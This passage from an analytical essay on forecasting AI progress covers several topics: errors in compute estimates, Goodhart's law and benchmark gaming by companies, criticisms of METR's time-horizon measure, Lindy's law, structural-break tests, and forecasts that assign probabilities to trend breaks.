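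Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by how far off they could be. The 90% confidence interval is a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports. If training compute grows 5× a year, a factor of 31 is more than two years of growth. Such errors have little effect on a long trend if they point in different directions, but a shared error in the estimates for recent models would change the slope.

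Imputation, which means estimating a model's undisclosed compute from its test scores, causes a particular problem. Researchers take models whose compute they know, fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and use it to find the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores. Epoch AI has fitted such a relationship to GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores rise by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

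Suppose models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP usually score 50% on this test, and models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP usually score 62%. A company then finds a better training method and reaches 62% with only 10²⁵ FLOP, but doesn't disclose how much compute it used. Imputing its compute from the score would give 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times too high. The improvement would then appear in the data as the result of more compute, when it actually came from the better method.

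Using the imputed figures later to study how scores depend on compute is circular. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the scores of ten models with known compute, then adds ten models with imputed compute, spread over the same range. The new points lie exactly on the line, so the slope stays the same. Its standard error falls by about half, even though the new points add no information about the relationship.

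Imputation can therefore hide the change at issue in the Lucas critique. If companies respond to a limit on compute by getting more capability from each operation, imputed figures will still show the old relationship. Epoch AI says researchers should exclude such estimates when they study how test scores relate to compute, and its database records the method used for each figure.

The problem is milder when researchers plot compute against the date. For its comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI imputed the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main results were about the same without those 11 models.

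Companies also control what evaluators can publish. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research there, and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

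That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But outsiders cannot check whether the evidence supports those conclusions, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason also implies that closer competition gives each company more reason to hide its methods, so forecasters may lose data just when the trend is most likely to change.

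### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

A company can also improve a published score by aiming at it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school that drills pupils on past exam papers may raise their marks without teaching them much more of the subject.

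In both Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique, a fitted relationship fails because people respond to incentives. Goodhart's law concerns the link between a measure and the thing it is supposed to measure. Lucas was concerned with how people's behaviour depends on policy, and that behaviour can change even if every measurement is accurate.

Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit illustrates only the Lucas critique. The credit changes when companies buy equipment, which makes the fitted equation wrong. The investment figures are still correct, because the companies did buy the machines, and none bought them to make the figures look better.

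Meta's use of Chatbot Arena in 2025 is a case of Goodhart's law. On this website, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Meta then advertised a rating of 1417 for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which put that version in second place. TechCrunch reported that the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

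Testing many versions raises the best score even if all the versions are equally good. If the ratings of 27 such versions differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above their true level. The experimental Maverick also differed from the released model, so the gap between them may not be due entirely to chance.

This kind of selection distorts a ranking more than it distorts a long trend. A company would need to test ever more versions to keep raising its scores this way, and the gains shrink quickly. Testing 270 versions instead of 27 raises the expected bonus only from about 20 points to about 28. Training for the test is a greater threat to a trend, because a company can do more of it every year.

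### Criticisms of METR's time horizons

Developers' training choices can alter the time-horizon trend because few tasks determine the result. During 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's original tasks were in that range. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. A developer could buy or create training data on the same topics, and might do so without thinking of METR, since customers pay for these skills.

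METR later enlarged its test, but the models improved too. METR (2026) reported in March that the test had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that were public. Almost all the difference came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from zero to 100%.

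Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The scores seemed legitimate to METR because Opus 4.6 is generally good at tasks that involve optimizing something. METR suspected that the drop just showed how much a few tasks can affect the result. A developer can therefore sharply raise a model's horizon by training it for one broad type of work, even without using the test itself.

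Because of the way METR fits a curve to each model's results, doing better on easy tasks can shorten a model's measured horizon. If METR counts Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, its horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real work. A computer scores them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with other AI agents. METR's researchers had acknowledged these differences and rated each task's "messiness", meaning how much it resembled difficult real work. In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

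Witkin also criticizes how METR timed people. Tasks averaged only about three successful human attempts each, mostly by professional contacts of METR's staff. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. When METR compared such people with its own engineers on problems in METR's code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task that METR lists as five hours long might take someone familiar with the work one hour.

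Defenders of the graph reply that the slope is unaffected if all the task times are too long by the same factor. Witkin answers that the factor probably varies, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. That would make the measured trend too steep, though perhaps not by much. Suppose METR's estimate for one-minute tasks is correct, but an expert could do its ten-hour tasks in two hours. A rise from one minute to ten hours, a factor of 600, would then be corrected to a rise from one minute to two hours, a factor of 120. A doubling time of seven months would become a little over nine.

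METR accepts many of the limits. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors reported METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. He added that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, and that developers can turn any automatically scored task into a training exercise. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do.

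He still stood by the long-run slope. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on it. The recent acceleration is less certain because most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, and a consistent error in those estimates could make growth in 2025 look too fast or too slow.

### Trends that become targets

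A published trend can also help sustain itself. Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around the same schedule, because a company that fell behind it risked losing customers.

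AI trend lines could work in a similar way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Witkin. If investors expect the line to continue, they may pay for the computing power that continues it. A simple model of this is

$$g_t = a + b\,g_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is this year's growth in orders of magnitude, $g_{t-1}$ is the growth that companies saw on last year's graph, $b$ is how strongly they try to match it, and $a$ is the growth that would happen anyway.

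Nobody knows how large $b$ is for AI, but suppose it is 0.5 and $a$ is 0.35. Growth then holds steady at 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or 5×, because 0.35 plus half of 0.70 is 0.70. If investment becomes harder to finance and $a$ falls to 0.25, growth drops to 0.60 in the first year, 0.55 in the second and about 0.53 in the third, and eventually settles at 0.50, or about 3.2×. The target makes the slowdown gradual but doesn't prevent it, and a forecaster who looks only at the first year sees half of the eventual fall.

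Companies can match a trend by buying more compute or hiring more researchers, which improves AI itself. They can also match it by training for the test that produces the graph. The trend then continues but no longer measures the same thing, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

### How much agreement between measures proves

The best reply to these criticisms is that separate measures have moved together. A company that trained only for METR's tasks would raise its models' time horizons but not their scores on other tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models. The method for combining them, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumes no link between capability and compute or task length, so the index does not depend on METR's timings of how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of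 Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the horizons differ.

This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one test, or cheating by one company, produced the overall rise. The argument is weaker if the same incentive affects all the tests. Developers improve models mainly on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks because they can be scored automatically. Scores on these benchmarks could therefore rise together, and faster than ability at work that is harder to check.

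Statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If the errors of $n$ tests all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, averaging the tests is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors in 59 tests have a correlation of 0.1, the tests provide about as much information as nine independent tests. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much as two. The true correlation is unknown, but adding more tests of the same kind does little to reduce an error they all share.

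METR's latest update offers some evidence of such an error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in performance at one date. Showing that judgement is also improving more slowly would require repeating the tests on later models.

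Companies may also differ in how hard they train for tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, compared with 1.4 times for all developers together. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, or that its earlier scores had been too low.

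Agreement between measures is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. Private tasks that evaluators write after a model's training ends are harder for developers to target, and so are results that matter for their own sake. Mythos Preview's partners found thousands of flaws in software they use, and memorizing a benchmark could not have raised that number. But a count of flaws also depends on how many organisations have access and how hard they search, so it cannot yet replace a series of test scores as a measure of growth.

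## Why trends often continue, and why recent breaks were upward

AI trends can break in many ways, but the main ones have continued despite many predictions that they would end. Training compute has grown roughly 4–5× a year since 2010, through the US chip controls, the EU's new duties and several stock market slumps. Recent breaks in capability trends have been upward.

### Causes that offset one another

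Growth in AI capability comes from chips, spending, data, algorithms and training methods. If these vary independently, total growth is steadier, relative to its average, than growth from any one source. Suppose four sources each add an average of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.10, or 40% of the average. Together they add an average of 1.0 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.20, or 20%, because a good year for one source often coincides with a bad year for another.

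For example, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's models barely improved in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Time horizons kept doubling throughout. A forecaster who had known in 2023 that pre-training was about to stall might well have wrongly predicted a break in the trend.

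Causes do not offset one another if something affects them all at once. If the four sources in the example always rose and fell together, the total would vary by 40% too. A market crash could do this, since it would cut spending on chips, experiments and staff at the same time.

Participants in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model disagreed about how far the argument extends. One expected the trend to break only if people stopped investing in AI completely or if AI massively accelerated research. Until then, this participant thought, a straight line would forecast better than a model that allows for moderate changes in investment. As evidence, they cited Moore's law, where the date predicts progress slightly better than the semiconductor industry's cumulative investment does. Another participant asked why a moderate change in investment would not at least bend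 the trend if a massive one would break it. The first replied that many effects push in both directions and usually cancel out unless they are very large.

Both may be right, because a moderate slowdown is hard to detect. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, a 10% cut in the logarithmic growth rate of compute lengthens the doubling time of time horizons from 7 months to 7.8. After two years, time horizons would be 21% below the old trend, which is well within METR's measurement error for a single model. Halving the growth rate would put them 70% below the trend.

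The evidence from Moore's law is weak. Investment in semiconductors rose fairly steadily for decades, so investment and the date predict progress about equally well. Their forecasts differ only when investment departs from its trend. The first writer conceded that cumulative investment would probably have predicted progress better than the date after 2010, when its growth slowed.

### Companies that adapt to keep progress going

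Lucas argued that fitted relationships fail because people adapt, but adaptation can also keep a trend going. A thermostat keeps the indoor temperature steady by making the heater work harder on cold days. Someone who saw only the indoor temperatures might conclude that the weather has no effect on the heating.

AI companies can behave similarly. Chinese developers got more out of each chip when the US restricted their supply, and their models stayed roughly six to nine months behind American ones. OpenAI made progress through reasoning training while its pre-training stalled. In both cases the relationship between compute and capability probably changed, as Lucas would have expected, but capability stayed close to its trend over time.

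A similar process could explain why time horizons grow steadily. Developers gain the most from fixing a model's most common failures, and failures that only appear in long tasks are rarer. If developers remove the same share of the remaining failures with each new model, the length of task that models can complete grows by a constant factor.

Companies can adapt to a shortage only if they have a substitute for what is scarce. A company that cannot buy more chips can work on algorithms instead. It would have no such alternative under the SAFE AI Act, because the bill would limit capabilities themselves rather than one of their inputs.

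### Naming a possible break does not date it

No process can grow exponentially forever, so AI trends must eventually flatten. Scott Alexander accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* but points out that this doesn't show when they will. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Solar power forecasters likewise kept predicting that growth in new installations was about to stop. Alexander picked these examples because the forecasters were wrong, but he also describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

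Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what causes it. For people who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, which is the rule that a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. The rule follows from assuming that an observer encounters the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend is $t$ years old, it will last at least $s$ more years only if that share is no more than $t/(t+s)$. Therefore

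$$P(\text{ends within } s \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+s}$$

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and it has an even chance of lasting another seven.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, when growth in training compute sped up | 16 | 11% |
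| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| Late 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 | 50% |
| February 2026, when OpenAI's pre-training sped up | 0.8 | 71% |

By Alexander's own account, a trend's age should be measured from the last time it changed shape. For any series that has recently accelerated, this makes the chance of another change soon much higher than 22%, though the formula does not predict the direction of that change.

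Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster knows only the trend's age. It spreads the risk smoothly, with a 12.5% chance that the trend ends in the first year and a slightly lower chance in each later year. The risk from known events is more concentrated around particular dates. Data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, and OpenAI's projections show compute growth slowing from about 2028.

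Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a new law will end the trend within two years. If that risk is independent of the 22% estimated from Lindy's law, the combined risk is about 38%. It is lower if the 22% already includes some of the risk from new laws. Lindy's law therefore works best as a starting point to adjust for pending laws and known dates.

### A flattening curve that new models overtook

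Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and estimated that growth had begun to slow at the curve's inflection point, 6 June 2025.

This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. None of the 15 models had a horizon above about four hours, which implies a ceiling of eight hours at most. New models soon passed it. According to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured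 horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

The paper's method gave a lot of weight to the newest models because it minimized errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimizes errors in its logarithm. A 10% error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon but only 12 seconds for a two-minute one, so a few recent models largely determined the curve. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's line, but METR had not fitted its line to minimize that kind of error. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that such comparisons were unfair and said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

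Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities, with an inflection point in November 2024, and one for reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. Overall growth slows each time a curve levels off, so exponential progress lasts only if new breakthroughs keep arriving. That may well be true, and in this respect the second model has held up better than the first. But it also implied that basic abilities were already levelling off, and OpenAI's pre-training then improved faster than it had in years.

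### Three measures that sped up

Three measures show faster progress than before:

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubled every 7 months, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 3.6 months | about 1.9× |
| Prediction error of OpenAI's models after pre-training (logarithm of perplexity) | Fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 | Falls 0.156 a year | about 7× |
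| Anthropic's internal capability index | March 2024 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 | about 2× |

The first speed-up has already made a large difference. The best time horizon was about an hour in early 2025. Over the next 20 months, the old trend would have raised it to about 7 hours, a quarter of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report.

A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the doubling time is fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

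Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated growth while the leading models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, but it does not explain the fast growth since early 2025, when their horizons were already longer than that.

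The growth rate of the time horizon may have changed only once. In early 2026 a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. Growth of 10× a year is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, METR's figure for November. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but this has not happened yet.

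Pre-training shows the largest speed-up, but its cause and importance are less clear. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees OpenAI's data as evidence against a plateau. A LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI applied two years of delayed research all at once, which would make the speed-up partly a catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. However, OpenAI has acknowledged that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

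Two broader capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, the pieces of text they write as they work. If so, better pre-training would raise scores by different amounts in different models. A forecaster should not assume that AI progress as a whole became seven times faster.

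### Competing explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from public models alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit that reading, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

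METR concluded that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposed that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Progress across the field is not four times as fast as it was at first, as it would be if reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again.

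This explanation fits the public data well. Epoch AI's results also give it some indirect support. Only one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration, and that test allows just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But METR also saw internal evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish, so outsiders cannot determine whether the explanation is right.

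### AI-assisted research as a regime change

Before AI contributed much to research, progress depended on people and computing power. Both grew at fairly steady rates, so the date was a reasonable substitute for them in a regression. If AI does a large share of the research, the speed of progress also depends on how good the models already are. A regression on the date leaves out this feedback.

A regime change is a change in rules, incentives or expectations, so a new research tool counts only if it changes one of these. AI changes incentives because, when a model can do useful research, a company earns more from each chip it uses internally and has more reason to keep its best model to itself. Expectations have changed too. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, the company said it had met that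 threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code does not mean proportionally more research. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimated that the eightfold rise implied coding agents had made researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

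Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the overall pace and gets a much higher figure. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year (0.70 orders of magnitude) and algorithms improve 10× a year (1.00), for a total of 1.70. If the total doubles to 3.40 and compute growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve by 2.70 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

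If researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{speed} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute}}$$

If compute grows as before, then making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the multiple needed today at about ten. That estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12×.

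The same reasoning implies that a faster pace is hard to sustain. Companies cannot hire people much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to keep progress at double speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would hold back AI-assisted research, but that a shortage could still hold it back later. A runaway acceleration is therefore possible but far from certain.

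AI coding assistants probably already contributed to the 2023–2025 data, a possibility raised in a 2025 forum post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. But the fitted slope allows only for their average contribution in those years, so the line will be too low if that contribution keeps growing. The post's author, who had doubted that AI would advance as fast as many expected, added a note in 2026: "It looks like I was wrong!"

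Other observers see AI-assisted research as a mundane extension of existing software, as Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI*. Chip designers have long used computers to design better computers, and the Moore's law trend stayed roughly steady for decades. On this view, AI is one more tool that offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The recent speed-ups are evidence against this view, unless reasoning training explains most of them.

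If AI-assisted research did cause much of the acceleration, it illustrates Lucas's general point, because the old slope stopped applying when the process behind it changed. But Lucas's argument does not predict the direction of a break. People who used it only as a reason to expect slower progress made as serious a mistake as those who extended the old line.

### Forecasts that expected too little

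Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

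Earlier in 2026, Todd thought it was too soon to tell whether AI progress was accelerating (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Todd noted that Claude Mythos was a single data point, and that its abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

Simple extrapolation did better than many expert judgements. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster pace continued. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from a different set of tasks and covers only public models.

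These results are a reason to distrust forecasts that assume an imminent slowdown, but they do not show that the next surprise will be upward too. The forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so a single cause, such as faster progress from reasoning training, could explain most of the errors. Investment was also rising fast during that period, so the results cannot show how well the same forecasters would do after a crash or a strict new law.

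## Forecasting when the regime may change

A forecaster who wants to allow for a regime change first needs to know whether the trend has already broken. Economists have tests for this, but most AI series are too short for them to work well.

### Testing for a break

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the best-known test in 1960. It suits a forecaster who has a particular date in mind, such as the day a law took effect. The forecaster fits one line to all the data and then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares the errors:

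$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

Here $S_0$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums around the two separate lines, $n$ is the number of observations, and $k$ is the number of parameters in each line (two, for its level and slope). Suppose a series has 20 AI models, and fitting two lines instead of one reduces the sum of squared errors from 2.0 to 1.2. Then $F$ is 5.3. If the trend had not changed, $F$ would exceed 3.6 only 5% of the time, so the test indicates a break.

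Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a test for a break at a chosen date can give a significant result because of a break at some other time. Epoch AI's search dated the bend in China's training compute trend to a year before the first chip controls in October 2022. A forecaster who had tested only October 2022 might have found a break there and attributed it to the controls.

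Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, showed how to test for a break without choosing a date. One version of the test calculates $F$ for every permitted date and keeps the largest value. A high value is more likely to occur by chance when many dates are tried, so the threshold has to be higher. For a line with two parameters, the threshold is about 5.9 in large samples, so the 5.3 in the example would no longer count as a break.

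Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks. Their procedure tests for one break, then for another, until it finds no more. Economists usually allow up to five breaks and require each segment to contain at least 15% of the data. In a series of 20 models, that is three models, and a line fitted to three points leaves almost no information about how noisy the data are. Boldea and Hall recommend finding the threshold for $F$ by simulation instead of using the published values. The forecaster generates hundreds of artificial series with similar noise but no break, and checks how large $F$ gets.

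Boldea and Hall advise estimating noise from the single line, because the alternative produces too many false alarms in small samples. But *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes simulations in which this type of test could be less likely to detect larger shifts. A large shift makes the errors around a single line look like noise.

Breaks near the end of the data matter most for forecasting and are the hardest to find. In a seven-year series with evenly spaced observations, the 15% rule excludes the most recent year from the search. Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that the classic thresholds also assume many observations on both sides of the break. Chow had a version of his test for only a few new observations, but Andrews (2003) points out in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* that it requires independent, normally distributed errors, however long the series is. Andrews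 developed tests that work with as few as one new observation, but they need a long, stable history for comparison, which AI series rarely have.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. A model's "compute multiplier" is 2 if it needs half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. In a test for a break in the trend across 17 frontier models, $F$ peaked at 26.5 for a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier's doubling time fell from 14 months before that date to 3 months afterwards.

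Fewer than one in 1,000 simulated series without a break produced such a high value, so the trend very probably changed. The date of the change is much less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on the same day in only 48% of the samples. The result also depends on the measure used, since the models' final scores in the same runs show no significant break.

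The tests also cannot distinguish a sudden break from gradual acceleration. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that, with enough data, the standard test will almost certainly report a break in a smooth upward curve such as a quadratic. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to early data and measured their errors on later models. On three of four capability measures, one line for reasoning models and another for the rest predicted best, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 in Epoch AI's capability index and October 2024 in METR's time horizons.

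A forecaster can detect breaks in a trend sooner by accepting more false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled, and the method is certain to detect a doubling. An alarm then raises the chance to only about 40%, which may justify a closer look at the data but not a new forecast.

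### Adapting after a break

A forecaster can give recent data more weight without waiting for a test to confirm a break. The simplest way is to drop older data, which removes out-of-date information but makes the estimated slope noisier.

Suppose companies release four frontier models a year, and each model's time horizon typically differs from the trend by 0.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6. Suppose also that a year ago, the trend growth in time horizon rose from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows how well a forecaster could estimate the new rate from different samples.

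| Data used | Average estimate (true rate 1.0) | Typical noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four years, 16 models | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Last two years, 8 models | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Last year, 4 models | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The one-year sample is right on average but so noisy that the two-year sample does better, even though half of its data are out of date. If growth had not changed, the four-year sample would be best by far, with a typical error of 0.04.

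METR based its first estimate of a faster trend from 2024 onwards on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A forecaster who had adopted the faster trend immediately would have made good forecasts, but with six points, a faster trend could also have appeared by chance.

Another method keeps the old model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. If the model's last forecast of growth was 0.3 too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 0.3. Hendry calculated how much error this correction can add. If the last error was just a random shock, an uncorrected forecast misses only the next shock, but a corrected one also contains the last shock, which the forecaster has mistaken for part of the trend.

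Suppose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude. The correction reduces the typical error from 0.32 to 0.14 if growth has shifted by 0.3, but raises it from 0.10 to 0.14 if growth has not shifted. It helps when the shift is larger than a typical shock. Adding only half of the last error gives a typical error of 0.19 after the shift and 0.11 without one.

Both methods work only after a break has affected the data, so they cannot help with a law that takes effect next year or a market crash that has not happened yet.

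### A forecast with a chance of a break

A forecaster can allow for future breaks by assigning them a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a quantity doubles three times a year and that each year there is a 20% chance its growth rate permanently halves. This break can happen only once and, for simplicity, only in the middle of a year.

There is a 64% chance that no break happens within two years, so the median forecast is the trend line's six doublings, or 64-fold growth. But there is a 20% chance that growth slows in the first year. In that case the quantity doubles 1.5 times before the break and 2.25 times after it, so it grows only about 13-fold.

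After five years, the possible outcomes are:

| Year of the break | Probability | Doublings | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 8.25 | about 300× |
| Second | 16% | 9.75 | about 860× |
| Third | 12.8% | 11.25 | about 2,400× |
| Fourth | 10.2% | 12.75 | about 6,900× |
| Fifth | 8.2% | 14.25 | about 19,500× |
| No break | 32.8% | 15 | about 32,800× |

The chance of a break in the first three years is 48.8%, so the median falls in the fourth row. The median is 12.75 doublings, compared with 15 on the trend line, so it is lower by a factor of nearly 5. An 80% interval runs from about 300× to 32,800×.

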